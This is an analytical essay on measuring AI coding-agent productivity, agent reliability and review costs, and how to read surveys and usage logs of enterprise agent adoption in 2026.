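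A more serious problem is that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from another account. The median pull request was merged less than half an hour after its author opened it. METR's maintainers accepted far less of the agents' code. A merge in Hua's data shows that a developer decided to keep the work, but not how long the developer spent correcting it first or whether a colleague would have approved it.

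Several kinds of improvement would leave the merge rate unchanged. If a developer used to spend 40 minutes correcting the agent's work before opening a pull request and now spends 10, each change still counts as one merge. Taking on harder work can lower the count. Someone who replaces ten one-hour fixes a week with four eight-hour features goes from ten merges to four, although the work done rises from 10 hours to 32.

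Hua found no sign of harder work in the week after an upgrade. Descriptions did not get longer or mention more files, and the share of new features did not rise. But one week may be too soon to see a change. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* covers developers at 500 companies who used the coding tool Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026. Low-complexity messages to the AI grew by 22 percent and high-complexity ones by 68 percent, and the move to complex tasks came four to six weeks after better models arrived. That lag is longer than Hua's upgrade windows and longer than the whole suspension. However, Cursor sells the tool, and the study counts messages, which are requests rather than finished work.

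Agents can also widen the range of work a person attempts, which a merge rate would not measure. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) found that developers used 2.5 more programming languages in the month they started using Claude Code, compared with an earlier average of 0.9. Some probably installed it because they had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language. The study also compares having an agent with not having one, which is a bigger change than a model upgrade.

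Quality after merging is just as hard to measure. Developers reversed only 0.3 percent of merged changes within 30 days, whichever model they had used, but Hua could not see bugs that people fixed in other ways. The share of changes that failed an automated check hardly moved after upgrades (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0), which is some evidence against a large improvement. Merging can also hide a decline in quality. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of Cursor users whose extra speed faded after two months, while code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers kept increasing.

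### The threshold reply

Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do, so a better model improves mainly on tasks they rarely give it. Hua cites Anthropic's survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, in which more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

People who expect rapid adoption can accept all of this and still argue that, although most upgrades change little, an occasional one makes an agent reliable enough for people to hand over a kind of work they used to keep. For example, a developer might delegate database changes only once an agent gets at least 80 percent of them right. Upgrades that raise its success rate from 50 to 60 percent and then to 70 would not change what she delegates, but after the next one, to 81 percent, she would delegate all of that work. A study of the first two upgrades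 would correctly find no effect on what she delegates, but it would be a poor way to predict the effect of the third.

Many programmers say coding agents began to work well in late 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model whose default result in Claude Code was generally right. Before that, he had to correct the agent so often that he did not use it daily.

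The best quantitative evidence that higher-scoring models get more work done comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched people who adopted AI coding tools with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their commits, or saved sets of code changes. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits declined and then levelled off under Opus 4 and 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. These people had already used the tool for months, so a sudden improvement in their own skill is an unlikely cause. Early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no similar rise.

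This evidence covers one jump, among unusually keen users, and includes less than a month of data after it. Commits are also an early stage of the work. Across all the tools they studied, Demirer and colleagues estimate a cumulative gain of 180 percent in commits but only 30 percent in releases, the finished versions that projects publish. So even a real jump in delegation may produce a much smaller rise in finished software.

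Hua's data also provide some evidence against the threshold reply. Willison names three turning points, and two of them, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, fall within Hua's study. He credits Opus 5.5 with a leap in 3D modelling and game design. Neither model detectably raised the merge rate. A defender of thresholds can answer that three days with Fable 5 gave nobody time to reorganise their work, and that most developers do not make games. Both answers are reasonable, but thresholds are of little use for forecasting if people identify them only afterwards.

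Other evidence points to gradual change. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on job tasks, found that success rates fell only gently as tasks got longer and were improving on short and long tasks alike. In Anthropic's usage data, the autonomy people give agents has also grown fairly steadily across releases. Individual developers could still have thresholds under both findings. If one developer's threshold is a 70 percent success rate and another's is 95 percent, and each has different thresholds for different tasks, thousands of sudden decisions add up to a smooth curve. Adoption would rise sharply only if many people had similar thresholds for the same work.

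### What would decide between the two readings

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found no study that varied the model generation while holding developers' experience and task difficulty constant. Hua's design comes close to holding experience constant, but it could measure difficulty only through rough signs such as the length of a description.

A decisive trial would randomly assign developers at the same companies to one of three successive models, without telling them which, for at least three months, which is long enough to include the lag in the Cursor data. Before the trial, each team would list its upcoming work, and someone outside the trial would rate the difficulty of each item. Researchers would then record which items people gave to the agent, how many minutes of human time each accepted result took, and whether a reviewer who did not know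 which model was used approved it. They would also count the faults that appeared over the next few months.

If benchmark gains matter little in practice, all three groups would delegate similar items and spend similar time on them. If gains matter mainly when a model crosses a threshold, two groups would look alike and the third would delegate distinctly harder tasks, with reviewers approving about as many of the results. If improvement is steady, the difference between the first and second groups would be about the same as between the second and third. The trial would need to be large, since Hua estimates that detecting even a 3-point change in merge rate takes about 650 to 1,500 developers who switch. It would also have to allow for people not using the tool, since in one field experiment that Hua cites, only 44 percent of the developers offered a coding assistant at one company took it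 up within 29 weeks.

Until someone runs a trial of whether a higher-scoring model gets more work done, forecasters have little reason to raise their estimates of finished work just because a new model scores ten points higher. A company's task records from two or three months after the release would be better evidence, if they show people delegating kinds of work to the model that they used to do themselves.

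## Working out whether an agent is reliable and cheap enough to deploy

A developer can correct an agent's work before merging it. But a company that wants an agent to handle thousands of invoices needs to know how often the agent will finish the whole job correctly, how many results a person must check, and what the remaining mistakes will cost.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right therefore completes a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9 percent cuts the agent's failure rate on that task from about 39 percent to about 5 percent.

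Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data fitted fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. If that chance is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 50 seconds or less.

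The formula treats every error as final, but agents can fix some of their mistakes. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated customer service for a computer-parts shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max got an empty search result and reported that the shop did not carry the cards, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched again by product name. If an agent gets 99 percent of steps right and fixes half of its errors, its effective success rate is 99.5 percent per step, and it completes 78 percent of 50-step tasks. If it fixes nine errors in ten, it completes 95 percent.

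Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors across 100 tasks of 50 steps each. If the errors fall at random, about 40 tasks fail. If each failed task contains five of them, only 10 tasks fail. The agent gets 99 percent of steps right in both cases.

Invoice processing shows this clustering. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. They marked a step as suitable for an agent if the records held enough similar examples, the next action was fairly predictable and the sums were not too large. By this test, 72.2 percent of steps were suitable, and 49.6 percent of purchases consisted entirely of suitable steps. An average purchase involves about five decisions, so if each step's suitability were independent of the others, only about 20 percent of purchases would have consisted entirely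 of suitable steps (0.722^5).

When Pal and Bhattacharya required the next action to be more predictable, 53.3 percent of steps still qualified for automation, but only 7.1 percent of whole purchases did. Most purchases pass through a few common steps, such as recording a delivery, and many of these failed the stricter test. A company could therefore automate most steps in a process and still need a person in nearly every case.

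Success rates can also fall faster with task length than the formula predicts, because a step may be harder inside a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Predictions based on an agent's success rate on short trial tasks may therefore overestimate its performance on long ones.

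In a later post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao shows that success rates by task length cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a failure rate that stays constant throughout the task, can produce the same pattern, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately easy. Running an agent on whole cases is a safer way to find out how often it finishes a company's work than multiplying its success rates on individual steps.

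### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on a case today may fail on the same case tomorrow. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of simulated customer service, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimates are:

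- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the benchmark averages the results over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 percent. The higher figure is relevant if a company can generate several attempts and reliably pick out a good one, as programmers sometimes can by running tests. It is less relevant to a customer's refund request, which an agent normally gets only one attempt to handle.

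In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only about 25 percent in all eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 61 percent chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded all eight times on only 2 percent of tasks. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. METR's data have a similar pattern. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

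A company can plan around an agent's failures more easily if they always fall on the same kinds of task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 of Calder's 100 kinds of invoice and always fails on the other 20, while a rival succeeds 80 percent of the time on every kind. Both average 80 percent, but pass^8 is 80 percent for the first agent and 17 percent for the rival. Calder can learn to send the 20 kinds that the first agent fails on to a clerk, but it can't tell from the kind of invoice when the rival will fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks similarly, into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

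Retrying a task adds cost without fixing much when an agent fails consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. In one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right all three times, and the failures tended to recur.

Newer models are not clearly more consistent than older ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant work. Newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability scores were moderately higher on τ-bench and barely higher on GAIA.

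This result is easy to misread because the score is designed to separate reliability from accuracy. Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, and if it improves to 90 percent on every task, its score falls to 0.64. Agents can therefore fail much less often while their reliability score stays flat. For deployment, it matters more whether an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

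### Choosing how much to review

An agent that gets a fifth of cases wrong can still be useful if a person reviews most of those errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, turn this idea into a procedure for deciding how much review an agent needs. They demonstrate it on audits of hospital records, where a typical question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

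1. Define success for one workflow. In the audit, the agent must answer yes, no, that the data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. It succeeds if its answer matches the reference answer.
2. Run the agent on representative cases. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases each and recorded every answer with the agent's stated confidence.
3. Choose the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. Here the policy is a confidence threshold: answers at or above it go through, and a person reviews the rest. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold using half of the cases.
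4. Freeze the policy, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the final test.
5. Test it on unseen cases, in this study the other 375. The system qualifies only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target, which guards against a lucky sample.

The combined reliability of an agent and its reviewers is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*, where *c* is the share of answers that go through without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. With the policy chosen for Claude Sonnet 5, 70.4 percent of answers went through without review, and about 84 percent of those were right. If reviewers get 90 percent of the remaining cases right, overall reliability is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86 percent.

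The table gives results for five systems at a target of 76 percent. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| System | Accuracy alone | Separation | Cases needing review | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | Yes |
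| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | Only with full review |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguishes its errors from its correct answers, so the same amount of review catches more errors. Although reviewers checked more of GPT-5.4's cases, about 78 percent of its answers accepted without review were right, compared with 84 percent for Sonnet 5.

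GLM-5.2's result shows why it is useful to test on unseen cases. Its estimated reliability was 76.2 percent, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5 percent. Chatrath and colleagues had already aimed five points above each target when they chose thresholds. That margin raised the share of policies that qualified, among those they tried across a range of targets, from 46 to 95 percent.

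Accuracy is still useful to a forecaster because more accurate systems tended to need less review. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and review share at this target is about −0.56. But accuracy was almost unrelated to separation (a correlation of −0.12), so a benchmark that reports only accuracy leaves out the part of the review cost that depends on separation.

The size of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is much less certain than its direction. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers get 90 percent of cases right. If reviewers were always right, GPT-5.4 would need review on 27.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 25.6 percent. If they were right 80 percent of the time, perhaps because they had too many cases to check, the figures would be 68.8 and 41.6 percent. The gap also narrows, to 46.9 against 41.6 percent, when success requires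 a sound audit process as well as the right answer.

Some of the differences come from how finely an agent states its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best separation, at 0.711, but had no confidence threshold that would bring it close to the target reliability. Its policy therefore overshot, with an estimated reliability of 87.4 percent and a review rate of 61.9 percent. For this reason, comparing systems over a range of targets is more informative than comparing them at one.

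An accuracy target of 76 percent is also low for important work, since it allows nearly one wrong answer in four. The study assumed that reviewers were 90 percent accurate, so no policy could exceed that level. At a target of 85 percent, every system needed a person to review more than 90 percent of cases.

### When the agent costs less than the present process

Using an agent pays if, for each case:

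agent cost + review share × review cost + error rate × loss per error < present cost

The error rate covers only mistakes that remain after review. The present cost must include the cost of mistakes people already make, or the comparison will be biased against the agent. Pal and Bhattacharya use a similar formula but calculate costs per step rather than per case.

This example uses 1,000 of Calder's invoices, with invented prices and error rates. A clerk costs €3 per invoice and makes 5 mistakes in the 1,000. The agent costs €0.20 per invoice and makes 30 mistakes. Having the clerk check an invoice costs €1, and she catches 80 percent of the mistakes in the invoices she checks. Calder could have her check none of the agent's invoices, all of them, or only the 300 where the agent's confidence is lowest. The example assumes that those 300 contain 25 of the 30 mistakes, which is optimistic compared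 with the clinical audit.

| Policy | Agent and staff cost | Mistakes left | Total if a mistake costs €40 | Total at €1,000 | Total at €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no review | €200 | 30 | €1,400 | €30,200 | €150,200 |
| Agent, 300 reviewed | €500 | 10 | €900 | €10,500 | €50,500 |
| Agent, all reviewed | €1,200 | 6 | €1,440 | €7,200 | €31,200 |
| Clerk alone | €3,000 | 5 | €3,200 | €8,000 | €28,000 |

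When a mistake costs €40, reviewing 300 invoices is cheapest. At €1,000 per mistake, it is worth reviewing every invoice, and at €5,000 Calder should keep the clerk. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

At €5,000 each, mistakes account for 96 percent of the cost of the fully reviewed agent. Running the agent for free would save Calder only €200, whereas halving the remaining mistakes would save €15,000 and make the agent cheaper than the clerk. Falling model prices should therefore do little to increase adoption in high-stakes work, although they could matter a great deal where mistakes are cheap and the agent does a lot of computing per case.

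The value of partial review depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors. If confidence didn't predict them at all, the 300 reviewed invoices would contain about 9 of the 30 mistakes, and the clerk would catch 7. At €40 per mistake, the total cost would be about €1,410, no better than with no review.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. If the agent processes 300 invoices in a pilot without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With a loss of €5,000 per mistake, an error rate of 1 percent costs €50 per invoice, while the clerk costs €28 including her own mistakes. So a flawless pilot of that size would not justify removing review.

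The rule leaves out the cost of setting up the agent. If connecting it to the ledger and testing it costs €30,000, and the agent saves €2.30 per invoice (as in the €40 column), Calder must process about 13,000 invoices to recover the money, which takes around six weeks at 10,000 invoices a month. With the same setup cost and saving, a task that comes up 1,000 times a year would take 13 years to recover it. Companies therefore have reason to start with frequent tasks and may never automate many rare ones, even if an agent could do them well.

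### How companies ran agents in 2025

Pan and colleagues found that among 60 deployed systems, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent for fewer than five. Their figures come from 20 interview studies and from the 86 survey respondents whose systems had reached a pilot or production, though not everyone answered every question.

Errors compound less when an agent runs for fewer steps at a time. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time. If a person checks a 50-step task every ten steps, a mistake usually means repeating ten steps instead of fifty. In 16 of the 20 interview studies, developers had also fixed the order of subtasks in advance, so the agent decided how to do each subtask but not which to do next.

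In 14 of the 20 studies, teams used ready-made models without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever the provider updated the model. Even without such training, switching to a new model could cause problems. One team kept older models running because its instructions and tests depended on how those models behaved. A better model may therefore take a while to reach agents that companies already use.

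People also did most of the checking. Of 31 systems with data on evaluation, 74 percent relied on experts, operators or users to judge the output, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own. Two teams used a policy much like the one in the clinical audit. A second model scored its confidence in each response, experts received the low-scoring ones, and the teams also checked a random sample of the rest, which can reveal errors that the confidence score misses.

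The survey behind these figures closed in October 2025, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through professional networks and events for agent developers, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A forecaster can use the 68 percent as a rough starting point for 2025, but the length of unsupervised runs has probably changed since then.

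## Reading surveys and usage logs of agent adoption

Pan and colleagues studied teams that had already built agents, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how many companies use agents. Surveys meant to measure that share put it anywhere from about one in ten to two thirds or more for 2026. Most of that range comes from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents.

### Why the figures range so widely

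A single survey can produce nearly the whole range of adoption estimates. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, by Tinkoff and colleagues, roughly 64 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The share scaling agents in any one function was far smaller. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, it was 12 percent in IT, the highest of any function, and 3 percent in manufacturing.

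The meaning of "agent" is as much a problem in reading these surveys as the stage of use. Sinequa, which sells search software to large companies, surveyed 740 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The text of its report, *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, puts the share with agents in live production at 51 percent, but a chart in the same report puts it at 76 percent. The text probably counts only the executives who chose "scaling" (36 percent) or "mature" (15 percent), while the chart also counts those who chose "initial production" (25 percent).

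Sinequa also asked what the companies' most advanced systems could do. Only 24 percent had a system in production that could carry out a task on its own, including 10 percent with several agents working together. Most of the rest had chatbots, search assistants or AI steps inside a fixed workflow. Just 13 percent of the executives said they could easily tell a real agent from a chatbot sold as one, which means many could not have accurately answered a plain question about agents.

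Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. For its report *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), Anthropic surveyed more than 500 technical leaders with the research firm Material. Of these, 57 percent said their organisations used agents for multi-stage workflows, and 16 percent said agents ran processes across several teams. Technical leaders work close to software development, where agents are most common, and might know little about the accounts department.

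Anthropic sells the models that agents run on, so it benefits from high figures. Sinequa gains if companies want agents, but also if they believe that rival products are only chatbots. Forrester, which sells research and advice, reports in *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents. Knowing who paid for a survey helps a forecaster decide which figures to check, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

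Two broader surveys ask about AI of any kind. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest figure. Gallup surveys employees and reports the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
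| Sinequa | 740 executives at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Company has agents in production | 51% or 76% by the executives' own description, 24% by Sinequa's definition |
| Anthropic and Material | Over 500 technical leaders | Organisation uses agents for multi-stage workflows | 57% (16% across several teams) |
| Census Bureau (Lichtenberg) | US businesses | Business used any AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
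| Gallup | Random sample of US employees | Employee uses any AI at work | 16% daily, 53% at least a few times a year |

### McKinsey's 2026 survey

McKinsey ran its survey online from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of global GDP. Of the 1,719 respondents, 36 percent worked at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Very few companies are that large, so the overall average doesn't describe the typical company or the typical large one. The separate results for large and smaller organisations are more useful.

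| Furthest stage reached with agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting | 18% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| No use | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Among large organisations, the share scaling agents rose by 13 points, while the share using them at any stage rose only from 70 to 73 percent. Most of the growth in scaling therefore seems to have come from organisations that already had agents. The share of large organisations still piloting or experimenting, which could start scaling next year, fell from 43 percent in 2025 to 33 percent now. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents stayed about the same.

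The 2026 figure for large organisations comes from 595 respondents, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about four points either way. A 13-point rise is too large to be due to chance if the 2025 group was of similar size. But the margin doesn't account for who chose to answer. People at companies that use AI heavily may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and several respondents could work for the same company.

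Companies are scaling agents more, but the share of respondents who report profit from AI has barely changed. In 2026, 37 percent said that AI had contributed to operating profit, about the same as the year before. About 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant, which was also unchanged. These questions cover all AI, and a company that began scaling agents in spring could hardly have seen the profit by June. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that companies scaling agents have already found them profitable.

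One in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said the same about agents. The 6 percent of respondents whose organisations had the largest profit effects from AI were about three times as likely as the others to report that cost had limited their use of coding agents. Those organisations also use coding agents more, so cost may become a more common limit as other companies increase their use. Even so, 60 percent of respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year.

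### Official and general surveys

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to how many American businesses use AI at all. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). The share stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). It has since reached 25.0 percent, according to Lichtenberg.

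Company size greatly affects measured adoption. The news site TechInformed reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but only 26.6 percent of employment. When Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees, their estimate rose from 18 to 32 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four.

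In McKinsey's survey, 59 percent of organisations with revenue below $1 billion were at least experimenting with agents. The Census figure for any AI use is much lower, even among businesses with 250 or more employees. It should be the higher of the two, because any company that uses agents uses AI. Part of the gap arises because the Census question covers only two weeks and could miss occasional experiments. McKinsey's smaller organisations are probably also much keener on AI than typical American businesses.

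The Census survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, but Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of only around 10 percent for the months they studied. With about 117,000 responses, sampling error is tiny, but that does not correct for differences between businesses that answer and those that do not. If 18 percent of the businesses that answered used AI and 25 percent of the others did, the true share would be about 24 percent.

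The wording of the question matters at least as much. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, which raised measured AI use from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The main European survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies. Using the relationship between narrow and broad use in Europe, the St. Louis Fed projected that 34 percent of US firms were already using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice what the broader Census question later found. A list may remind people of uses that a general question would not, such as sales forecasts in software they already own.

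The Census Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives a longer list of examples, including marketing and pricing. The 25.0 percent figure probably includes some answers to the new wording, so part of the rise since May may reflect the changed question rather than new use.

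Gallup found that in August 2026, 16 percent of US employees used AI daily, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year. A year earlier, the figures were 10, 23 and 45 percent (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use grew the most proportionally, which suggests that people are using AI more regularly as well as trying it for the first time. These figures combine people who have an agent process invoices with people who ask a chatbot to shorten an email.

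Gallup also found that 49 percent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. On its page, Gallup describes this as 49 percent of organisations, but the share of employees can be very different from the share of organisations. Suppose five companies with 1,000 employees each use AI, and 95 companies with ten employees each do not. Then 5 percent of the companies use AI, but 84 percent of the employees work for one that does.

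Surveys of executives can give even higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the difference between such surveys and the Census to weighting. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, so which firms are surveyed and how the questions are worded probably matter too.

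### How much to discount stated plans

Surveys often record what companies intend to do, and news reports can easily turn those intentions into forecasts. McKinsey's survey is a rare case where expectations can be compared with later reports. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had, about 44 percent of the share that had expected cuts (14 ÷ 32).

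Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who took part in both years, so a change in who answered does not explain the gap. Reported cuts also fell short of expected cuts in every business function they asked about. In 2026, 39 percent of respondents expected cuts over the coming year. Multiplying that by the same 0.44 gives 17 percent, which is a better first estimate than 39.

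Plans to use AI at all have been much more accurate. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* compared the AI use that businesses told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later. Expected and reported use differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

An error of 2 points is large when the change is only 3 or 4 points, so it is better to compare the expected change with the actual one. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, or about half as much. Since May 2026, firms have instead underestimated growth. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the Census figure for early May as 19.8 percent. Lichtenberg reports that actual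 use is now 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months ago, which implies a prediction of about 22.7 percent. They expected a rise of 2.9 points and got one of 5.2, or 1.8 times as much, though the new wording may account for some of it.

A forecaster can apply either kind of correction with one formula:

forecast = present share + follow-through × (planned share − present share)

Lichtenberg reports that 25.0 percent of businesses use AI now and 28.2 percent expect to be using it in six months. A forecast can multiply this expected increase of 3.2 percentage points by follow-through, which is the actual change divided by the expected change in similar past cases. A follow-through of 0.5, as in 2023, gives a forecast of 26.6 percent, and one of 1.8 gives 30.8 percent.

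A forecaster has to judge whether companies' plans for agents resemble past plans to start using AI or past plans to cut jobs. A business starts using AI when one employee opens an account, sometimes without its managers planning it. To cut jobs, managers have to reorganise work and trust the new arrangement enough to let people go. Extending agents across departments is closer to cutting jobs, so 0.44 is a reasonable starting point. But that figure comes from one year and one kind of decision, so a careful forecaster would also try values such as 0.3 and 0.7.

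In Anthropic's survey, 16 percent of organisations already ran agents across several teams, and 29 percent planned to deploy them for projects across departments in 2026. If these groups did not overlap, the total would reach 45 percent if all the plans were carried out, or 29 percent if 44 percent of them were. If the planners included all of the 16 percent, only 13 percent would be new, and the same follow-through rate would give a total of 22 percent. A forecast of 22 to 29 percent is therefore more sensible than one of 45 percent. The survey also found that 81 percent planned "more complex use cases", but this doesn't help the forecast because almost any change would fulfil such a plan.

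### What usage logs add

Usage logs record what people did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or understanding of the word "agent". Johnston and colleagues' study of OpenAI's Codex is the most detailed example from 2026. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, or about 38 percent a month.

Use differed enormously between groups. The table covers people who used Codex or ChatGPT in the 28 days up to June 11. Output tokens are the pieces of text the models generated for them.

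| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

All three groups had access to OpenAI's technology, so model quality cannot explain the whole difference between them. Johnston and colleagues point to conditions such as access to company files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for review. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well. They also have a reason to use Codex that no other firm's employees have, because their employer sells it.

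Logs can show how quickly agent use spreads inside a company. At OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their output tokens, and within another month about 75 percent. The rise coincided with training sessions and an internal campaign to use Codex more widely. An annual survey would have recorded only that these departments had adopted agents sometime that year.

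Usage logs can also separate light use from heavy use, which a yes-or-no survey question cannot. During one week in June, 67.4 percent of Codex users with organisational accounts never ran two agents at the same time. Among OpenAI staff, 10.7 percent never did, and 28.6 percent ran at least five at once at some point.

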